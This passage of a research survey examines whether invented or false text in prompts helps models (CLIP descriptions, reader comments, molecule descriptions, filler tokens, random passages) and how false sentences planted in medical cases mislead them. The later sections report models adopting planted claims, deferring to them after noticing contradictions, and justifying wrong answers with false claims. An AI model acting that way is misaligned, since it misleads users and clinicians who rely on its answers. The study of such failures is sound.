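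*DELL* (2024) offers better evidence that the content of the comments matters. Its generator writes comments in the role of readers with different attributes, such as political affiliation. When all the imaginary readers were Republicans, or all were Democrats, the detector generally did worse than with a mixture. If any extra text had the same effect, mixing viewpoints should have made no difference.

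It is less clear what would make such a comment a hallucination. The reader is fictional, but the opinion may be reasonable, and a remark that a story's source looks unreliable may be correct. The comments could help the detector by giving it the language model's own judgement of the story, written as if by several readers.

Researchers have mostly checked whether the comments are realistic. In DELL's evaluation, people rated the comments highly for relevance and for fit with the imagined reader, though agreement between raters was modest (kappa 0.22). *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026) had a language model rate 500 generated comments on the same two qualities. The generated comments scored higher overall than real ones and varied less. Neither rating measures whether a comment's claims about the story are true.

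### Random words did as well as descriptions

The most informative control comes from research on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that turns images and text into comparable vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each possible class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and picks the closest. An extension called DCLIP adds details written by GPT-3, an early large language model, so that one phrase might mention a waffle's round shape. It scores each class by the average over its phrases:

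score(class) = average similarity between the image and each phrase for the class

This raised accuracy, but many of the details were irrelevant or wrong. For example, GPT-3 listed webbed feet as a feature of "Peking duck", which is a dish, and described some foods by their smell, which a photograph cannot show.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's details with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". They called this version WaffleCLIP. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of images.

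| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's details for that class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| A random set of GPT-3's details, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| GPT-3's details with the words shuffled | 57.55 |
| GPT-3's details for a different class | 55.03 |

The nonsense produced the same gain as the descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions did better than the nonsense by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

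Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each phrase shifts the vector for a class in some accidental way, and averaging over 30 phrases reduces the effect of each shift. On eleven sets of images, scoring each class by only its best-fitting phrase lowered DCLIP's accuracy from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% that CLIP achieved without any details. This suggests that the details themselves were not useful. Adding random noise directly to the vectors did not help, so the variation had to come from text.

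The last row of the table is close to the matched control that the molecule experiments lacked, because the swapped details come from the same model and have the same style but describe the wrong class. In this experiment, accuracy with the swapped details was 3.5 points lower than with the right details and 2.3 points lower than with no details. It was also lower than with nonsense text.

Swapping the details lowered accuracy on satellite images from 43.3% to 33.6%, though that result varied a lot between runs. It made almost no difference for birds or pets, perhaps because a detail such as "feathers" fits many species. The control is imperfect, because some swapped details happen to be true and some of the originals are false.

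Accurate context could help considerably. Adding only the general category of the images, such as "food" or "land use", raised CLIP's average from 57.34% to 58.96%, although only five of the eight sets had a usable category. Accuracy on satellite images rose by 8.1 points, probably because labels such as "Industrial" are vague on their own. GPT-3's details may have helped too, since adding them to random text plus categories raised the score from 59.47% to 60.21%.

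### Choosing descriptions that work

Later studies tried to separate the effect of a description's meaning from the effect of averaging. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, noted that every phrase in DCLIP and WaffleCLIP repeats the class name, so even a useless phrase gives CLIP another version of the name. They therefore kept the class name in one phrase and removed it from all the others.

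They also developed a way to choose better descriptions. CLIP first uses the class names to pick a few likely classes for each picture. The method then uses labelled pictures to find descriptions that fit one of those classes better than the others. For example, "sailing through the air" separates an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" fits both.

The averages below are new calculations from their scores on seven sets of images.

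| Descriptions used alongside the class name | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.6 |
| GPT-3's own descriptions of each class | 51.1 |
| Chosen with labelled pictures from a random pool | 51.7 |
| Chosen with labelled pictures from GPT-3's descriptions | 54.0 |

GPT-3's descriptions helped little until Ma and colleagues used real pictures to select the ones that distinguished the classes. The selected descriptions added 3.4 points, compared with 1.1 for text chosen from the random pool. These scores are slightly optimistic because, for each set of images, Ma and colleagues report the score from whichever weighting of the class name and the descriptions worked best.

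Another test left class names out of the text. GPT-3-style descriptions, written here by the newer Llama 3, gave only 3.5% accuracy on birds, while randomly assigned descriptions gave 0.4%, about the same as guessing among 200 species. The chosen descriptions gave 41.5%, but that figure is inflated because CLIP had already used the class names to narrow the choice to three species.

Descriptions that lead to similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much visual information they contain. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names and used each set of descriptions to measure how alike pictures were. They then checked whether the same pictures were neighbours according to DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Random descriptions agreed with DINOv2 much less than meaningful ones did, although both had led to similar accuracy.

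Descriptions from newer language models have had mixed results. *microCLIP* (2025) found that GPT-4o's descriptions gave higher average accuracy than GPT-3's, and that accuracy on flowers rose by 3.1 points when the classifier had no further training. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) replaced "A photo of a" plus the class name with descriptions by GPT-5.4. Results improved on several of the nine image sets but were about the same overall.

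### Guessing at a hidden animal

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" to describe useful techniques well before people used it to criticize chatbots. "Face hallucination" meant adding plausible detail when enlarging a small, blurred picture of a face. In 2017, Bharath Hariharan and Ross Girshick "hallucinated" extra training examples for classes with only a few pictures by applying variations learned from classes with many. These examples are invented, but each has a label, and researchers can test the resulting classifier on real pictures.

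Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Hallucinations to Reduce Manual Prompt Dependency in Promptable Segmentation*, use "hallucinations" to mean mistakes, but try to benefit from them. Their system, ProMaC, marks the pixels in a picture that belong to an object, a task called segmentation. It receives one general instruction, such as "camouflaged animal", for a whole set of pictures.

ProMaC gives LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as input, the whole picture and its halves. For each image, LLaVA names the animal and its surroundings and estimates the animal's position. A half may show only part of the animal or none of it, so LLaVA has to guess from the surroundings, and it may guess a leopard from grass, for instance. In one example, a caterpillar looks so much like a leaf that LLaVA labels it a leaf when given the whole picture, but the guesses from the halves help ProMaC find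 the caterpillar.

Next, ProMaC checks the guesses. An image generator paints over the place where the animal may be, leaving only background. LLaVA then scores possible answers for the original picture and for the altered one, and ProMaC combines the two:

final score = 2 × score for the original − score for the altered picture

Suppose "leopard" scores 3 on both the original picture and the altered one, while "lion" scores 2.5 on the original and 0.5 on the altered one. "Leopard" stays at 3 and "lion" rises to 4.5, because only the score for "lion" depended on the part the generator painted over. Another program, SAM, outlines the chosen object, and ProMaC uses that outline to repeat the check, usually for four rounds in total.

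The table shows the average error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for camouflaged animals and polyps (growths in the bowel). GenSAM is an earlier system that also works from one general instruction.

| System | Camouflaged animals (CHAMELEON) | Polyps (CVC-ColonDB) |
|---|---|---|
| GenSAM | 0.073 | 0.244 |
| ProMaC without the check | 0.061 | 0.311 |
| ProMaC | 0.044 | 0.176 |

On polyps, the unchecked guesses led to more errors than the earlier system made. The check also helped in a task that involved no deliberate guessing, raising LLaVA's accuracy on questions about objects' locations from 73.1% to 75.4%.

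It is harder to tell how much the guesses themselves contributed. On another collection of camouflaged animals, using halves as well as the whole picture reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.042. But half a picture also gives the model a closer view, which may account for some of this gain. Adding quarters, which are more likely to miss the animal and make LLaVA guess, raised the error to 0.049. Replacing LLaVA's guesses with random animal names would help separate these effects, but Hu and colleagues report no such test among their main experiments.

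### Background knowledge for answering questions

A language model can also write its own background notes before it answers a question. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) showed a model a few questions paired with helpful statements that people had written, then had it write similar statements for new questions. Adding the model's statements to the prompt set new records on three tests of common sense, without further training.

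Generated passages have outperformed retrieved ones in question answering. According to *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023), Yu and colleagues had models such as InstructGPT write a passage for each question instead of looking one up. The generated passages contained the correct answer more often than the top search results did, and a separate model answered questions better with them, a benefit that came from the generator's knowledge rather than its errors.

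*Beyond Factuality* (2023) introduced CONNER, a method for evaluating the truth and usefulness of generated knowledge, along with qualities such as relevance and coherence. Lower factual accuracy did not significantly reduce task performance, and relevance and coherence mattered more than small factual mistakes.

The rating scale limits what that finding shows. Human raters were told to give a passage the lowest mark for factuality if it contained even one error, so a nearly perfect passage with one wrong date gets the same mark as a complete fabrication. The finding supports the claim that text containing errors can help, but it gives no reason to add errors or to expect mostly false text to work equally well.

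### Which inventions reach the classifier?

The cases differ in what happens to the invented text before the system gives its result.

| Invented text | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Answers in HyDE | Real documents replace them |
| Guesses in ProMaC | The system checks them against the picture |
| Class descriptions in Ma and colleagues' method | Labelled pictures determine which ones it uses |
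| GPT-3's class descriptions in DCLIP | They reach the classifier unchecked |
| Reader comments | They reach the classifier unchecked |
| Background knowledge | It reaches the answering model unchecked |
| Descriptions of molecules and paired image captions | They reach the predictor unchecked |

HyDE, ProMaC and the selection method can all work despite bad inventions because each uses real data between the invention and the result. The molecule experiments had no such step, so HyDE's success is weak evidence that hallucinated descriptions should help there.

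WaffleCLIP's explanation doesn't easily apply to the molecule predictors either. Its random words worked because CLIP averaged over many phrases for each class, whereas a molecule's prompt contained only one description.

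## Why might false text help a model at all?

A generator writes its description from the molecule alone, without measurements or access to the true answer. The description, true or false, should therefore add nothing for a predictor that already has the molecule in its prompt. If it does help, real predictors must not be extracting everything they could from the molecule. There are many possible explanations for this, and in most of them the errors are not what helps.

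### A description contains nothing new

Call the molecule X, the true answer Y and the description D. A fixed generator makes D from X and from the random draws that settle its choice of words, and those draws have nothing to do with Y. It follows that

I(Y; D | X) = 0

The term on the left is the information D gives about Y to someone who already knows X. Suppose an ideal predictor studies a molecule and correctly puts its chance of entering the brain at 30%. The chance is still 30% after the predictor reads the description, because the generator was equally likely to write those words whether or not the molecule enters the brain.

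An ideal predictor captures everything that a structure implies. A real predictor may be unable to infer what the structure implies, or it may lack chemical information that the generator learned in training. In either case, a description can help without contradicting the equation.

### Information that a model can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted enemy messages. In the usual mathematical sense, the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting them makes the information usable without adding any in the usual sense.

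To measure this, Xu and colleagues choose a set V of predictors, such as all models of a certain kind. Each predictor gives the true answer some probability p, and its loss is the average of −log p. H(Y | X) with the subscript V is the lowest loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and ∅ stands for seeing nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

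The difference H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, D) measures how much a description D helps a predictor that already has the molecule X. It can be positive even when I(Y; D | X) is zero. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a feature computed from the input "can only make existing information more usable". For example, `[N+]` in a SMILES string marks a positive charge. A predictor might have learned that charged molecules rarely enter the brain but fail to apply this to the symbol. The sentence "this molecule carries a positive charge" would then help, even though the string already contains that information.

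Under this definition, extra input never hurts, because Xu and colleagues require the set V to include predictors that ignore it. A language model with fixed weights is a single predictor rather than the best of a set, and it may be unable to ignore a bad description. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell with text from every generator.

There is good evidence that models fail to use what they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many models, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, answer "walk", although the car has to be there. In a larger test, models chose between two similar scientists after reading a biography that fitted both and one fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight model set-ups, the error rate in one version of the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of these errors came from models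 that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A sentence that led such a model to use the right fact might therefore help it without teaching it anything new.

### Knowledge from another model

If descriptions help by supplying knowledge, a predictor should gain more from a better-informed model's text than from its own. Yuan and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check. The table shows the average change from the SMILES baseline across the six predictors other than GPT-4o.

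| Whose description the predictor read | Average change in ROC-AUC (points) |
|---|---|
| Its own | −0.4 |
| One of the five other models' | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o's | +3.9 |

This pattern is expected, since GPT-4o was probably the best-informed of the seven. The first row is uncertain, however, because it includes Llama-3.1-8B's low score with its own text. That score was about ten points higher in the temperature experiment, and using the higher score would make the first row about +1.3.

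GPT-4o also gained 5.4 points from descriptions it wrote itself, so no second model supplied any knowledge. If that gain is more than luck, either writing the description made GPT-4o's own knowledge easier to use, or the text helped for some reason other than the chemistry it described.

### A phrase can be false and informative

Suppose that a generator wrongly writes "naphthalene core" for 70% of the molecules that enter the brain and for 40% of those that don't. None of the molecules contains naphthalene, so the phrase is false every time. If half of all molecules enter the brain, the chance for a molecule with the phrase in its description is

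(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

For a molecule without the phrase, the probability is 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. Ranking molecules by the phrase alone would give a ROC-AUC of 65%, about the same as the best predictor average in the molecule study with PubChem's facts. In V-information terms, the phrase lowers the best possible loss from 1 bit to 0.93 bits.

A generator could easily develop a habit of writing "naphthalene" whenever a molecule has several aromatic rings and few groups that attract water. Such molecules tend to dissolve in fat, which helps them cross into the brain. The word would describe the structure incorrectly but still track a real property of the molecule.

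The phrase "naphthalene core" is informative only because the generator writes it for 70% of one group and 40% of the other. If the generator wrote it for 55% of both groups, the phrase would be just as false but would leave the odds even. If the generator wrote "several aromatic rings" for exactly the molecules that now get "naphthalene core", the new phrase would be true and equally informative.

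The predictor also has to associate the phrase with the right answer. It hasn't been trained on the patterns in the generator's text, so it can rely only on the words' usual meanings. "Naphthalene" suggests a fatty molecule, which happens to favour the right answer. If the generator wrote "sugar core" at the same rates instead, the phrase would contain the same information but would probably push the predictor towards the wrong answer.

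### True statements and leaked guesses

The simplest explanation for why a description with errors can help is that its true statements help and its errors do little harm. If so, correcting the errors should preserve or increase the benefit. Indirect evidence mostly supports this. PubChem's facts helped more than generated text for six of the seven predictors, and in the search experiments with HyDE, larger generators produced more useful passages.

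A description can also contain the generator's guess at the answer. The generator isn't told which question will follow, but when a compound resembles known antiviral drugs, the generator may write that it "may inhibit viral replication", which nearly answers the HIV question. Such a remark might be unsupported, and so count as a hallucination, yet be right more often than chance. Someone who saw only the descriptions should then be able to predict the answers. He and colleagues found that masking key hallucinated words changed many predictions, as one would expect if those words hinted at the answer. A leaked guess helps when it is right, so this explanation doesn't attribute the benefit to falsehood either.

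### More room to compute

Perhaps the content of the false text hardly matters and the model just benefits from a longer prompt. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Every extra token between the question and the answer gives the model another place to store and combine intermediate results, even if the token is only a dot.

In early tests, commercial models gained nothing when researchers replaced their written reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small models could learn to use such filler only with training designed for it. Much larger models can use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

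| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letters | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | Find 3da − 79 from a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. On the first task, scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse, so disordered text can hurt performance.

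Brauer and colleagues also showed that the models were calculating at the filler positions. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the model's internal state at the dots from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second. In 13% of cases, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

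This explanation fits the molecule results poorly. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, while five of the seven molecule predictors have about 7 or 8 billion. Even Qwen 3 480B gained only on the letter task. The position of the text is also a problem, because filler before the question did not help in these experiments, and the molecule prompts put the description after the SMILES string but before the question. A transformer reads from left to right, so at that point it could work on the molecule but not on the property the question would ask about.

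Extra computation also cannot explain why GPT-4o's descriptions helped more than other models' under the same length limit, or why faithful and hallucinated captions of similar length would differ in how much they help.

### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

Studies of reasoning go further, replacing a model's intermediate text with text that is wrong for the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned to write out a trace first, a record of each step taken by the standard search algorithm A\*. A third group trained on each maze's correct solution but with the trace from a different maze.

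| Training data | Solved, same type of maze (%) | Solved, cave-like mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces and correct solutions | 83.3 | 11.7 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace but solved slightly more mazes. In a second experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on one kind of cave-like maze and tested them on another. Correct traces led to 62.1% accuracy and swapped traces to 95.4%.

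When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then rose again as the swapped share increased. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If falsehood itself had been useful, swapping a few traces should have raised accuracy slightly.

The results are mixed for ordinary language. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared training with correct traces, incorrect traces and no traces. Incorrect traces worked best on one set of questions, correct traces on another and no traces on a third.

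Models trained only on correct reasoning can also reach correct answers through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied school mathematics problems and found that the reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at a reasoning depth of 15 operations and 31.6% at a depth of 23.

These experiments show that intermediate text doesn't have to be correct to be useful. They are weaker evidence about descriptions in a prompt, because the maze models learned how to use the traces from hundreds of thousands of examples. A molecule predictor has had no such training with descriptions and may treat them as true.

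### Leaning towards yes or no

Added text can also make a model more likely to answer "Yes" regardless of the input. A uniform shift could explain gains in accuracy, such as those on skin lesions, but not Llama-3.1-8B's gains in ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the inputs. A uniform shift doesn't change that ranking.

An uneven shift can change the ranking too. A description might make a predictor rely less on a misleading cue, which would matter most for models that start below chance. Or a false statement might offset an error the predictor already makes, as the invented blood vessel feature did in the skin-lesion case. Such statements help on average only if they counter the predictor's bias more often than they reinforce it. A developer who knew about the bias could correct it directly.

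### Random documents

The best-known claim that useless text helps comes from research on question answering. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from Google searches, a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and other passages picked at random. The random passages came first, and the useful one was next to the question. Adding four random passages raised the accuracy of the model MPT from 21.5% to 29.3%, and adding fourteen raised Llama 2's from 56.4% to 58.6%. A third model, Falcon, became less accurate.

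Random passages also helped Llama 2 when an ordinary search supplied the other passages and might have missed the useful one. Reddit posts and sentences made of random words worked even better than Wikipedia passages. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text keeps a model's attention from collapsing onto too few words.

Random text helped, while one passage that was related to the question but lacked the answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. A hallucinated description is also related to the question, so if it helps in the same way as random text, an unrelated paragraph should help at least as much.

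In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, got the same results, and then looked for the cause. The original instructions limited answers to five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer. The program also cut off every answer at 15 tokens. With these settings, Llama 3 was right only 14.6% of the time when given just the useful passage. Most of its outputs were blanks followed by phrases picked up from the instructions, such as "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding random passages made these failures less common.

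Mazuryk and colleagues then removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, used each model's normal chat format and allowed 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy with 0 and with 14 random passages.

| Model | Original settings | Revised settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
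| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

With the revised settings, every model did slightly worse when given 14 random passages, though Qwen2.5 still gained two points with another wording of the instructions. Most of the original benefit appeared because the earlier settings had lowered the baseline score.

The molecule experiments may have a similar weakness. Their baseline prompt was just a string of symbols followed by a question, and three of the seven predictors scored clearly below 50 with it. Cut-off answers did not cause this, because the predictors chose between two permitted words. The gain might have been smaller if the baseline prompt had been better worded, even without any description.

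### "Implicit counterfactuals"

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a false description works as an imaginary variation on the molecule. They compare it to a counterfactual explanation, which is a way to explain a machine learning program's decision. Researchers change an input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. If replacing one group of atoms changes the prediction from "toxic" to "safe", that group probably mattered.

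The analogy with counterfactual explanations is loose, because those compare the results for two inputs that differ in a known way. The predictor gets one molecule and one description, with no sign that the description is hypothetical, and answers with a single word. To use an error as a counterfactual, it would have to detect the error, treat it as a variation and infer something from the difference before producing any text. A predictor that can detect a structural error has also parsed the structure correctly, so it needs less help.

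Other statements in the same paper fit explanations that assume less. Yuan and colleagues write that the errors "align with decision-relevant patterns", which is equally true of the invented naphthalene. Their central hypothesis is that a description helps "regardless of factual accuracy", and such a benefit would not depend on errors. Hallucinated captions cover a wider range of meanings, according to He and colleagues. This would fit the counterfactual idea, but a wider range also offers more hints at the answer.

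In the first version of the molecule study, Yuan and Färber looked for the mechanism inside the predictor, Llama-3.1-8B. They took GPT-3.5's description of the thymidine-like molecule and coloured each word by its attention score. Attention is the step in which a transformer draws on other tokens while processing one, and the score measures how heavily it does so. Apart from common words such as "the", the highest-scoring words were about elements and structure, including "carbon", "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "ring". The phrase "potential applications in drug discovery" also scored above average. They concluded that the model focuses on hallucinated content.

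But the molecule does contain carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and a ring, so the analysis shows attention to true statements at least as much as to false ones. It covers only one description of one molecule, and a high score doesn't show whether a word pushed the answer towards "Yes" or "No", or affected it at all. To find out, one has to change the word and see whether the answer changes, or alter the model's internal state, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. Attention also can't be the whole explanation, because Falcon3-Mamba, which improved with every generator's text, belongs to a family of models that work without it.

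### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing studies rarely change one thing at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) is a useful example of how to do so. Its training examples combine wrong reasoning with a right answer, right reasoning with a wrong answer, or wrong reasoning with a wrong answer. Each combination is tested with six types of error, two positions for the error and ten levels of corruption, which gives 361 trained models including one trained without errors. Studies that use descriptions of molecules likewise need to vary whether the text is true separately from which answer it suggests.

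For each molecule, a chemistry program could compute its structural facts and turn them into a true description of about 100 words. A false version would change only a few of those facts, such as the number of rings or the name of a group. A separate model that never sees the molecule would then read each text and estimate the chance that the answer is yes. Researchers would keep only the pairs of texts with nearly equal estimates, so that neither text is a stronger clue to the answer.

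The same molecule would also get a shuffled text, with the words of the false version in random order, an irrelevant text of the same length, about lighthouses for example, and no text at all. In an extra condition, the researchers would reverse the answer that the description suggests without changing how many of its statements are true. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result | Do the errors themselves help? |
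|---|---|---|
| True statements do the work | True text beats false text, and shuffled text helps little | No |
| The generator's guess leaks | True and false texts tie, but reversing the suggested answer reverses the effect | No |
| Extra tokens allow more computation | All orderly texts help about equally | No |
| Text shifts the model towards yes or no | Accuracy changes, but ROC-AUC hardly does | No |
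| Random text helps | Irrelevant text does at least as well as false text | No |
| Errors offset the predictor's bias | False text beats true text only when the two suggest different answers | Yes, for some inputs |
| False text acts as a counterfactual | False text beats true text even when both suggest the same answer | Yes |

Several explanations could each be partly right, so the sizes of the differences would matter as well as their order. Repeating the experiment with each text after the question would be a fairer test of the extra-computation explanation.

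The experiment would take little compute. Because the predictors need no training, researchers could use all 2,039 molecules in BBBP instead of the 205 in the test set. If the true and false versions led to different answers for about a fifth of the molecules, the difference in accuracy between them would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

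## When does false text in a prompt do damage?

False text does the most damage when it bears directly on a factual question and the prompt contains nothing to counter it. In a 2026 medical test, one false sentence cut average accuracy from 71% to 38%. The studies that found benefits reported averages over many cases, and an average can rise even when some correct answers become wrong.

### One invented detail in a medical case

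Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six models 300 short medical cases. Each case included one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. The models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. In a similar test, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 adopted the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

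These figures measure how often a model accepted invented information, not how often that information changed a diagnosis. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on answers. For each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong option. In one example, a false threshold attributed to a medical authority led a model to abandon the right way to manage a melanoma.

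Across 11 model set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one such sentence changed 51.5% of the answers that had been right without it. Most of the changed answers matched the option that the false sentence supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions, but its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 29.9%. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of cases saw potential for serious harm in 38.2% of them.

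The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Reviewers agreed 84.3% of the time that the original answer was still correct after the addition, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable. The added sentences were also written to support a wrong answer. A generator that describes a molecule or a photograph isn't given the question, so many of its errors will be irrelevant and some will support the correct answer. The experiment shows how strongly a false statement can affect a model's answers, but not how often an accidental one does.

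### The predictor treats the description as evidence

A language model computes its answer from all the text in the prompt. Measured and invented values both appear as ordinary text, so unless the prompt includes their sources, the model can tell them apart only by their wording and what it learned in training.

The laws of probability show why this matters. Suppose a predictor puts the chance that a skin lesion is melanoma at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then reads that the lesion has a "blue-white veil", a recognised warning sign. The new odds should be

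new odds = old odds × P(claim | melanoma) / P(claim | other lesion)

If a dermatologist reports the veil ten times as often for melanomas as for other lesions, a report of it raises the odds of melanoma from 1 to 4 (20%) to 10 to 4 (71%). But if a generator invents the veil equally often for both, the chance should stay at 20%. A predictor that treats the invention as a dermatologist's observation will still raise it to 71%. It was only luck that the invented "naphthalene core" didn't cause this error.

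Models' written reasoning is consistent with this account. *VisualTrust* (2026) tested models on videos with a claim displayed on the screen. Depending on the model, misleading claims overturned 23% to 53% of the answers it had got right without them. In a sample of reasoning from three models, the reasoning cited the claim as evidence for 75% to 100% of the overturned answers and 4% to 5% of the answers that stayed correct. Some models relied on the claim even after noting that it contradicted the video.

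Noticing a false statement therefore does not always stop a model from going along with it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) also shows this, using health questions that contain a mistaken assumption. GPT-5 explicitly addressed a false assumption in 88 of 100 questions but went along with one in 73, so at least 61 of its answers did both. Claude Opus 4.5 addressed one in 78 questions and went along with one in 60.

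### What makes the damage larger or smaller?

A warning in the prompt can greatly reduce the damage, which suggests that models often accept false statements they could recognise as false. The damage also depends on how official the false statement sounds and what else is in the prompt. The table compares pairs of conditions within each study.

| Study | Outcome | More harmful condition | Less harmful condition |
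|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | Adopted the invented detail | No warning: 65% | With a warning: 8% |
| Omar and colleagues, six models | Adopted the invented detail | No warning: 66% | With a warning: 44% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Right answers lost | False sentence attributed to an authority: 69.5% | Average for all false sentences: 51.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Right answers lost | One false sentence alone: 51.5% | False sentences plus a true one for the right option: 18.7% |

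The effect of official wording also appears in real hospital documents. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added one invented recommendation to each of a set of discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted false claims in about 32% of cases overall and almost 47% when the claims appeared in discharge notes. Generated descriptions of molecules and skin lesions tend to have the same professional tone.

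True text can also mislead a model. *MisleadQA* (2026) used questions that each model could answer correctly without help. In 75% of cases, a false statement about the subject led models to the wrong answer it supported. A true statement that did not apply to the question did so in 29% of cases, but the average was only 21% for the five models other than OLMo-2-13B, an older model.

Greater capability does not reliably protect a model from false text in its prompt. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was the only frontier model that followed reality more often than misleading context, at 55% of the time. The others followed reality 14% to 45% of the time. In tests on the Qwen3 family, most of the damage came from worked examples in the prompt, which may influence a model more than a single description does.

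### Generated passages against retrieved ones

When a generated passage and a retrieved one disagree, a model may base its answer on the generated one even if it is wrong. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this by giving models two passages of about the same length for each question, one written by a language model and one that a search program had found in Wikipedia. The test used only questions for which exactly one of the passages led the model to the right answer. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions from Google searches when given both passages.

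| Model | Generated passage was right (%) | Wikipedia passage was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 |

The models' bias toward generated passages remained even when a passage contradicted a model's own knowledge, so agreement with that knowledge does not fully explain the bias. It mattered more that generated passages resembled the question more closely and were complete, whereas the search program used Wikipedia articles cut into pieces of about 100 words.

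For GPT-4, preferring the generated passage was reasonable on average, because that passage was the right one in 1,120 of the 1,883 conflicts. Always following it would have given 59.5% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 61.5%. But GPT-4 got about 628 questions wrong even though the Wikipedia passage in its prompt was enough to answer them. All four models are from 2023, and newer ones may handle such conflicts differently.

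### Early errors lead to later ones

False text in a prompt can also come from the model's own earlier output. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Committing to an answer first led the models to make errors they could otherwise have avoided.

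*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one unsupported claim raises the chance that the next is also unsupported. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. That model's rate of unsupported claims was 29% after a supported claim, so it was about 50% after an unsupported one.

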